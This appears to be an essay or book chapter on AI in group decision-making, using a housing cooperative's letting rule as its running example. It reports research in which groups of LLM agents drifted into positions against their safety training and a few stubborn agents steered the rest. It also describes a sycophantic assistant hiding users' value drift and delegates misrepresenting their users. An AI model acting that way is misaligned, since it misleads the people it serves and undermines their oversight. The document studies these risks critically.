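AI agents also influence each other. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports on research by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia. They gave each of 50 agents one of two random letters as its opinion. An agent then saw everyone else's letter and chose again. Neither letter was better, and nobody told the agents to agree. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus always became unanimous, while groups running the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

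A follow-up study gave AI agents a version of Asch's line-matching test. Alone, they matched the lines perfectly. When told that a group had chosen the wrong line, they began to choose it too, more often if the group consisted of "scientists" or "judges" than "kids" or "chatbots". In a third study, groups of 50 agents sometimes settled on positions that went against their safety training, because early exchanges had produced a false majority. A few agents programmed to hold such a position permanently could push the rest into it, and the rest still held it after the researchers removed those agents.

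In 2025 Ashery and colleagues studied the naming game, where pairs of agents score points by choosing the same word. The agents developed a shared convention without central direction, and the group could favour one word even when individual agents had no preference. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) then varied the group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Every agent in a group ran on the same model and remembered its last five encounters.

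Interaction within a group could strengthen a preference, create one or reverse it. On its own, Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay", but in groups of six or more it preferred "gay". GPT-4o started out neutral between "White" and "African", but larger groups of GPT-4o agents settled on "African" more often.

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
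| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a small group, whichever word gets ahead early usually wins, so luck matters a lot. In a large group, luck matters less, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to past encounters decides the result. Testing agents one at a time does not reveal this tendency. All four models favoured "her" and "his" about equally at first, but groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her", and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his".

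Size had a different effect in De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, where very large groups split into factions. Agents in those experiments could see everyone's opinion, whereas agents in the naming game saw only their partners' choices. Operators should therefore test a system of agents at the size and with the connections it will have in use.

Moral judgements can shift in groups too. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit more people. Each model answered alone, then in groups of two or three copies that discussed the case for six rounds. In cases of direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable after discussion, though GPT-4.1 did so reliably only in groups of three. Ratings did not change significantly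 in cases of indirect harm, such as flipping a switch.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they pay more attention to consequences. The models shifted for other reasons, which varied by model. Some became less sensitive to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. A panel of AI agents might therefore be more likely than a single agent to accept trading ten people's sleep for sixty people's income, although these experiments did not test such everyday trade-offs.

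These results are weak evidence about how people conform. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that researchers should study societies of agents in their own right and not only as simulations of human society. They add that Ashery and colleagues' agents were nearly identical and had only two conventions to choose between. De Marzo also stresses that his agents had no memory and nothing at stake.

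The results matter to people who rely on groups of agents. If the cooperative asks five copies of a model to review a draft and all five approve, that is weak evidence that the draft is good. If members' assistants negotiate the quiet hours among themselves, the members should compare the outcome with what they originally asked for.

### How values could get stuck

An AI can also make people conform to their own past. Tomašev and colleagues modelled how value lock-in, where a group's values stop adapting, could happen if everyone had a personal assistant that learned their values. The model represents a person's values as a set of numbers, and four forces change them at every step:

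- Exploration changes them slightly at random.
- Social influence pulls them towards the average of her contacts' values.
- AI influence pulls them towards the assistant's record of her values.
- Learning pulls them towards the values that suit her present circumstances.

The assistant keeps updating its record, but the record is a running average of her past values, so it is always somewhat out of date. When circumstances change, learning pulls her forward and the assistant pulls her back. If they change at a steady pace, and social influence and random changes are left out, she ends up a fixed number of steps behind:

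steps behind = (1 + a/u) / w

Here *a* is the strength of the assistant's pull, *u* is how quickly it updates its record, and *w* is how quickly she learns from her circumstances. The researchers' standard settings are 0.1 for *a*, 0.1 for *u* and 0.05 for *w*. With these settings she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence on her. If *a* rises to 0.4, she is 100 steps behind. If the assistant never updated its record, she would fall further behind with every step.

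Suppose half the cooperative starts working from home, including a member whose AI assistant learned years ago, when she was out all day, that she doesn't mind noise at noon. The assistant still books her cleaners for noon and leaves complaints about noise out of the messages it drafts for her. She may take longer to notice that she now minds the noise, and her neighbours will take longer to hear about it.

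In the model, people use an assistant less if its record differs from their own values. This creates what Tomašev and colleagues call a trust trap. If the assistant holds back change in a person's values, those values stay close to its record, so she keeps trusting it even though both are out of date. A sycophantic assistant makes the trap harder to escape because its flattery hides the difference from her.

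Norms raise a further problem because residents also adapt to each other's views. In one version of the model, institutions follow the population's average values. If institutions adjust as quickly as people learn, and the other settings stay the same, society changes at one third of the pace that outside events alone would produce, compared with one half if the assistants have no influence. Because people's values lag, institutions change more slowly, which gives people less reason to change.

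After a single sudden change in the simulation, people with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly influential ones remained badly adapted. In the basic equations, the second group would eventually catch up as long as their assistants kept updating, so the delay in this part of the model is long but not permanent.

The size of the delay depends on assumptions nobody has measured. Everyone in the model has an assistant, people generally respond to influence in the same way, and each force acts in proportion to distance, so no one rebels against advice. The population never changes, although new generations, or new tenants, are one of the main ways norms change. Real assistants may pull much less or encourage people to reconsider.

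The model also assumes that people ought to adapt when circumstances change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as the erosion of human rights, and that attachment to older values might protect people in those cases. If the cooperative were turning into a hotel, an assistant that had a record of what members once wanted from their homes would be useful.

One proposed assistant reduces its pull on a person and updates its record of her faster when her values no longer suit her circumstances. This works in a simulation, where the program is given the best values. In real life, an assistant would have to guess them, and a wrong guess would be another way of steering her. As a simpler precaution, the cooperative could ask members about their norms and preferences again each year, without showing them their earlier answers.

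### Private answers first

The easiest protection against conformity is to ask members for their answers before they see anyone else's, including the AI's. In Lorenz and colleagues' data, the combined first guess was closer on a logarithmic scale to the truth than an individual's first guess in 77 per cent of cases. The operator should keep these first answers even if members later change them, because they may give the better estimate on a question of fact. When the group is making a decision, members should be free to revise their answers, and the difference between the first and revised answers shows how far the process moved them.

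This does not help if members have already asked the same AI at home. The operator can ask whether they did, and check whether those who say yes give unusually similar answers. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests making use of the people who resist influence when combining estimates. That could help on questions of fact, but some people hold out because they are stubborn, and in a vote it would treat members unequally.

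### Reflection before discussion

An AI could also help people work out what they think before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested this with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies, such as police use of live facial recognition, in a text chat. Beforehand, participants spent seven minutes in one of three ways:

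- They talked to an AI that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Its instructions told it to stay neutral.
- They answered similar questions alone in writing.
- They watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had talked to the AI had better discussions, scoring on average 0.31 standard deviations higher for quality than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the groups that had written alone. The first difference means that about 62 per cent of the AI groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

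Gemma 4 31B, the language model that had guided the reflection, also scored the discussions on criteria such as justifying a position and respecting counterarguments. Its scores may therefore have been biased towards a style it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. They found the scores reliable, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

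The trial is weaker evidence that reflection protects independence. Before hearing from their group, 30 per cent of participants who talked to the AI changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23 per cent of those who wrote alone and 17 per cent of those who watched the video. By the end, people in all three conditions had moved about equally far, and the direction did not differ between conditions, which is some evidence that the AI did not steer them. But during the discussion, the gap between a group's most extreme members narrowed most among those who had talked to the AI, by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.45 after writing alone and 0.37 after the video.

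Li and colleagues suggest that reflection may have prepared people to build a deeper consensus. That would help if the cooperative were seeking terms that hosts and night workers could both accept. But if it were estimating how many guests will come next summer, the same narrowing of views could remove useful differences. The operator should therefore record members' answers both before and after the reflection.

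### Holding back the totals

Lorenz and colleagues mention research on music downloads, in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once people saw how often others had downloaded it. A running total on the noticeboard could do the same for a proposal. If the first ten voters happen to be hosts, everyone who votes later sees a one-sided count.

Lee and colleagues suggest delaying the display of totals in prediction markets run by AI agents, where agents might otherwise follow early signals and suppress minority views. They have not tested this. In the cooperative, hiding the totals until voting closes would have almost no downside. Hiding them permanently would leave pluralistic ignorance in place, so on questions about norms, the mediator should publish the full distribution of answers once members have responded privately, then let them discuss it and answer again.

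### An AI that disagrees

The operator could also add an AI dissenter, an agent that argues against whatever view is winning. According to social impact theory, as Dolan describes it, conformity depends partly on whether the group is unanimous, so a single objection from the agent might make it easier for a member to voice her own.

In the research on agents, a few stubborn agents could bring a whole population of other agents to their position, and the population stayed there. People may be harder to persuade, but an AI dissenter that argues well for a bad position can still bias their decision. It should be labelled, have no vote, and argue against each camp in turn. Members may also learn to ignore a dissenter that objects to everything.

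The mediator does not need to invent objections if someone already has one. It could ask the night workers for permission to quote what they wrote in private without naming them and, if they agree, present it to the meeting before anyone else speaks.

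## Deciding how much authority the result should have

When the cooperative meets to discuss letting, it will have a draft rule that a mediator wrote. Members need to know whether that draft is background reading or already the rule. The operator should settle this before anyone writes an opinion, because people write differently when the result will bind them and a mistake in a binding text does far more harm.

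### Five degrees of authority

| Degree | What happens to the draft rule |
|---|---|
| Informing members | Members read it and do what they like with it |
| Advising a decision-maker | The committee reads it, then writes its own rule |
| Setting the agenda | Members vote on it at the next general meeting |
| Binding unless overturned | It takes effect in a month unless enough members object |
| Binding | It takes effect at once |

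*Democratic AI is Possible* offers a related scale, the Democracy Levels, inspired partly by the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars. It starts with a body that can decide alone, such as a company or a committee, and measures how much of that power the body has handed to a democratic process:

- **Level 0:** The body decides alone.
- **Level 1:** The process informs the body, which interprets the result as it wishes.
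- **Level 2:** The process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the body amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance.
- **Level 3:** The decision binds the body, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed remit.
- **Level 4:** Binding processes start automatically under stated conditions, so the body cannot avoid them by never asking.
- **Level 5:** Democratic processes also control when and how the group uses such processes.

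Informing and advising both belong at level 1. The scale has no separate level for setting the agenda.

Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution arguably reached level 1, because the company decided how to edit and use what people wrote. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules in advance for editing and accepting the text. Meta's Oversight Board operates at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but only at level 1 when it gives wider policy advice. Meta did not design the board to represent the public, so a high level doesn't by itself make a process democratic.

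The Democracy Levels measure how much power a committee hands to its members, whereas the table above measures how much power the AI's text has. Either can change without the other. If members vote on an AI's draft and the vote binds the committee, the process is at level 3, even though the AI has decided nothing.

### The power to choose the ballot

A mediator that sets the agenda can determine the result without changing anyone's vote. The cooperative's majorities form a cycle, in which each of the three proposals beats one of the others, so the mediator can get any of the three results by choosing which two to put to the meeting. Members need a way to add options of their own, with a threshold low enough for a small group to reach.

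### What each degree demands

*Democratic AI is Possible* lists qualities to check before handing over power. They include whether participants represent the population, whether the process resists manipulation, whether outsiders can understand and verify it, and whether the body in charge can legally bind itself. It warns that moving up a level with a poor process can commit a group to a poor decision. How good a process has to be depends on the setting. For a building of 100 people, reasonable demands might look like this:

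| Degree | Recruitment | Transparency | Appeal | Who can change the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing members | Anyone who wants to take part | How many replied, and that an AI wrote the text | A correction beside the text | The operator |
| Advising a decision-maker | An invitation to every affected group | The committee's reasons for departing from the advice | A letter to the committee before it decides | The committee, after telling members |
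| Setting the agenda | An invitation to every member, at hours night workers can manage | The prompt, the counting rule and the rejected drafts | Extra options and amendments | Members, by vote |
| Binding unless overturned | The same, with a check that everyone received the draft | The same, plus the results of tests for bias | Objections that suspend the rule | Members, with no changes before the deadline |
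| Binding | A real chance for everyone bound by the rule to take part | Enough for anyone to check how the inputs produced the result | An independent panel that can set the rule aside | Members, by a vote in which the mediator has no role |

The number of objections needed to overturn a draft deserves particular care. If it takes 20, the ten night workers cannot stop a rule that ruins their sleep, and even if it takes ten, they cannot stop it when one of them is on holiday.

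Using AI may make recruitment harder. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a study in which 1,850 German participants were less willing to engage in deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They were reacting to the idea of AI facilitation, since the study did not test actual AI output. But if sceptics stay away, a binding result will still apply to them, even though they had the least trust in how the group reached it.

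### The case against binding results

Revel and Pénigaud accept that AI can help a group understand itself but reject its use for binding decisions. They build on Habermas's idea that democratic politics runs on two tracks. In cafés, unions and newspapers, people discover problems and reasons without having to decide anything. Parliaments, courts and other formal institutions then make decisions and justify them to the public. Revel and Pénigaud place AI-assisted judgement on the first track, where it can reveal agreement that people had overlooked and let them answer in their own words rather than in a pollster's categories.

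As an image of the alternative, they recall Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one person and then decides who will run the country. Their argument against giving a real system such power goes roughly as follows:

1. People can give informed consent only to a procedure they understand. Everyone can see how one person, one vote works, and can see that everyone else sees it too. A language model gives people's words weights that nobody can readily inspect.
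2. People must be able to hold whoever decides to account. A model can produce a plausible reason for almost any result, but it has no stable commitments and bears no responsibility.
3. People must be able to withdraw authority. If they defer to a machine because they think its judgement is superior, nobody seems qualified to overrule it.

Conclusion: a binding AI judgement would weaken a group's ability to govern itself, which is what discovery was meant to strengthen.

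### Votes and committees compress opinion too

Ordinary procedures also lose information. A ballot on letting records nothing about suitcases or night shifts. A committee reduces a hundred people's views to those of three, and its members may have reasons they never publish. Even in a simple vote, the result can depend on the counting method. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, four of seven voters rank the candidates A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. Candidate A wins on first choices, with four votes, but B wins under the Borda count, by nine points to eight.

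They raise this objection themselves, and answer that a vote, however crude, makes people's equality visible, while officials remain answerable for what they do. This is a good answer when the alternative is a free-form summary that takes effect as a rule. Members can recount sixty raised hands and replace a committee that ignores them. Greater accuracy would not make up for losing these powers. A group can knowingly bind itself to a coin toss, even though the toss adds no wisdom, because everyone understands how it works.

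The argument is weaker against systems in which the AI has a smaller role. If a computer runs a Schulze count of members' own rankings, anyone with the ballots can check the result. A group can also reduce the lack of accountability by requiring a committee that adopts an AI's text to defend it as its own. And if members vote on the draft, the vote makes it binding. The machine's hidden weights still affect which draft reaches them, but members can reduce this agenda problem by adding options.

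Making a text binding unless someone overturns it is harder to defend. Members formally stay in charge because they can object, but those who are busy, asleep during the day or unused to the formal English used in committees may never do so, and their silence would then count as consent.

### Accepting a decision one voted against

A decision also needs "losers' consent", political scientists' term for the losing side's willingness to accept a result as legitimate. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could strengthen this consent in an experiment with 181 people in the United States.

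Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong priority for domestic applicants. The researchers divided them into four groups: one had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and views before voting, one explored a display of other participants, one did both, and one did neither. The display placed each person by predicted support for the proposal and by how relevant their experience was. Viewers had to open three profiles, from low, medium and high supporters, and could hear recordings of those people describing their experiences.

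Everyone then saw a decision that went against their own vote. People without the display saw little more than the result and a short statement that the majority had decided.

Among people who had not been interviewed, the display raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, so the typical viewer trusted it more than about three-quarters of those who saw no display. It also made them feel they understood the decision better. Its effect on willingness to abide by the decision was about half as large and less certain. Among people who did not see the display, the interview raised the sense of being heard by 0.51 standard deviations but did not significantly increase trust.

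The effects of the interview and the display were not additive. Among people who had also been interviewed, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. The display did not measurably change support for the policies, which suggests that it helped people live with disagreement without changing their minds.

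This is encouraging for a building where somebody is bound to lose. The night workers might accept a result more readily after hearing a host explain that the income pays for her mother's care. But the researchers fixed every outcome in advance and chose which profiles to display so that average support matched the announced result. The recordings were genuine, and one participant who had rightly suspected that the percentages were not real felt reassured on hearing their own. A display like this can evidently raise trust in a result that no vote produced, so an operator should never offer members' trust as proof that a process was fair.

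### Delegates that deliberate for people

Most people won't spend an hour on interviews and displays for every question their town or building has to settle. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public platform where AI delegates take part on people's behalf.

A delegate first interviews its user and keeps notes in a free-text memory. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open deliberations and joins those where it judges it knows enough. It writes an opinion from memory, ranks the candidate statements, and may propose one of its own. The Schulze method determines the winner. If the user sends the delegate to a particular deliberation, it first interviews her about the topic.

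By May 2026, the platform's 159 delegates had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. This saves human attention. If each opinion had taken a person 15 minutes, about as long as a question took in the Habermas Machine experiments, the total would have been roughly 600 hours. Low and colleagues don't report a measured saving, and time spent checking a delegate's work would reduce any saving.

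Users seem to check their delegates very little. Of 91 people whose delegates ran on the platform itself and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed them to an action that might misrepresent them. There are signs that the delegates were inaccurate. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory resembled each other more than opinions based on an interview about the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but the delegates may well have been expressing the language model's usual view instead of their users'. Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive.

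Mistakes also persist. When a user corrects her delegate's memory, this changes what it writes in future but not what it has already contributed elsewhere. When someone adds a new statement, the platform inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking until each delegate next reviews it. Suppose a night worker's delegate has ranked four drafts, and a host's delegate adds a fifth that abolishes quiet hours. The platform puts the fifth draft third on the night worker's list, above two that she may much prefer.

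The winning statements were also often too vague to serve as rules. Two AI judges rated how ready they were to put into practice, giving them average scores of 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9, but one judge rated its statements as representing the delegates much less well.

Suppose the night worker's delegate accepts a draft in which quiet hours end at two, although the worker sleeps until four. The delegate cannot be held responsible for that concession, for the reasons Revel and Pénigaud give. The worker can fairly be held responsible only for what she approved, and the platform's edit button does not show that she approved anything. The operator that counted the concession should therefore be responsible for it. It would be safer to let delegates gather information and try out compromises, but to treat any concession as an abstention until the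 person confirms it.

### What authorities do with the result

The people in charge may ignore the result of even a good process. In *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy*, Leighninger (2026) looks back over three decades of citizens' assemblies and similar processes and finds that technically excellent ones often produced recommendations that had no effect on policy, while more modest ones sometimes changed it.

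If a council doesn't act on an assembly's recommendations, the money spent on the assembly is wasted. Fulay and colleagues note that an assembly can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Revel and Pénigaud report that only about 8 to 13 per cent of the people invited typically accept. A city that wanted 100 members would have to invite roughly 800 to 1,250 people. AI can cut the cost of hearing from more of them, but it can't make a council act on what they say.

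Leighninger finds that officials follow through more often when they promise in advance to put recommendations to a vote or to respond by a set date. Governments that make such promises may already have intended to act, so the promise is probably not the whole cause. Support can also fade if the final vote comes long after the public took part. He also thinks a process needs many residents who follow it without being members, since officials answer to the whole electorate.

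Processes with a regular place in the political calendar can build this wider support. In Oregon, panels of citizens review ballot measures before the public votes. Research found that just becoming aware of the panels' work changed voters' sense of their own political influence. The panels have only modest authority, since voters make the decision, but voters get the reviews in time to use them.

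Companies have also mostly used the results only to inform their decisions. OpenAI decided for itself which proposals from its 2025 consultation to adopt, much as Canadian officials decided what to report from the consultation on their country's AI strategy. Participants had no way to insist on anything in either case.

### The dispute of November 2026

Meanwhile, the leaders of the largest AI companies were arguing about a much greater transfer of power. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed sources for the employees' views, but also cited public remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical"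 decisions to AI. He had also said that there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he argued AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that his view on tasks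 was "mixed" and that he accepted some uses might have to slow down or stop. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing what they build, a criticism Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft supported. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its original report.

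The stated positions on AI governing are close, and Amodei and Altman both called handing governing over to AI "a terrible idea". These positions leave open how much a system can do before completing tasks becomes governing. Writing a rule for a hundred people looks like a task, but if a committee always adopts the system's text, it has let the system govern.

This can happen without anyone choosing it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take increasing control of companies and governing bodies. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable rather than good. He urged his audience to reject the consensus. The published lecture, *The Silent Consensus*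 (Ball, 2026), notes that the views are his own.

### The cooperative's rule on lets

The cooperative should use the mediator's draft only to set the agenda. Members should vote on the draft, and their vote should bind the committee. This puts the members at level 3 of the Democracy Levels.

The result should do more than advise the committee. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision harms people who didn't make it, when those people can't easily opt out, and when the effects are large enough to justify the trouble. A rule on lets meets all three conditions. The night workers would bear the noise, they can't readily move, and losing sleep is serious. If the chair runs a letting business, the committee is also a poor judge of the advice.

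Letting the draft take effect by default would give it too much authority, because it would put the burden of organising on the people least able to come to meetings. That approach might suit a new layout for the noticeboard, which would do little harm and which the operator could reverse in an afternoon.

Before the mediator starts, the committee should promise in writing to hold the vote at the next general meeting and to carry out the result. Any five members should be able to add an option or amendment, so the night workers could still do so if a few moved away. The meeting should hear the strongest objections in the objectors' own words, and members should rank all the options on one secret ballot, with a rule for ties agreed beforehand.

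The mediator can still do a lot of good by revising the draft. Suppose the new draft makes hosts responsible for their guests and requires them to pay into the repair fund for each breach, so that the thirty opponents don't have to police quiet hours themselves. If the opponents then move quiet hours from last place to second, quiet hours beat unrestricted letting by 65 to 35 and still beat a ban by 70 to 30. This removes the cycle, so neither the order of voting nor the choice of options can change the winner.

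But the opponents may not change their minds, and then 65 members would still prefer unrestricted letting to quiet hours. The night workers therefore need a protection that does not depend on good drafting. Members could agree at the outset that a rule without daytime quiet cannot pass if most residents who sleep by day object. This would give ten people a veto over one term of the rule, but not the power to impose a ban. Some hosts will resent this protection, and members may reject it, but they should decide openly, before anyone knows which draft it will affect.

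The rule should lapse after a year unless members renew it, and three upheld complaints about noise should trigger an earlier vote without needing the committee's permission. The committee should hear those complaints itself, because people can ask committee members on the stairs why they decided as they did.
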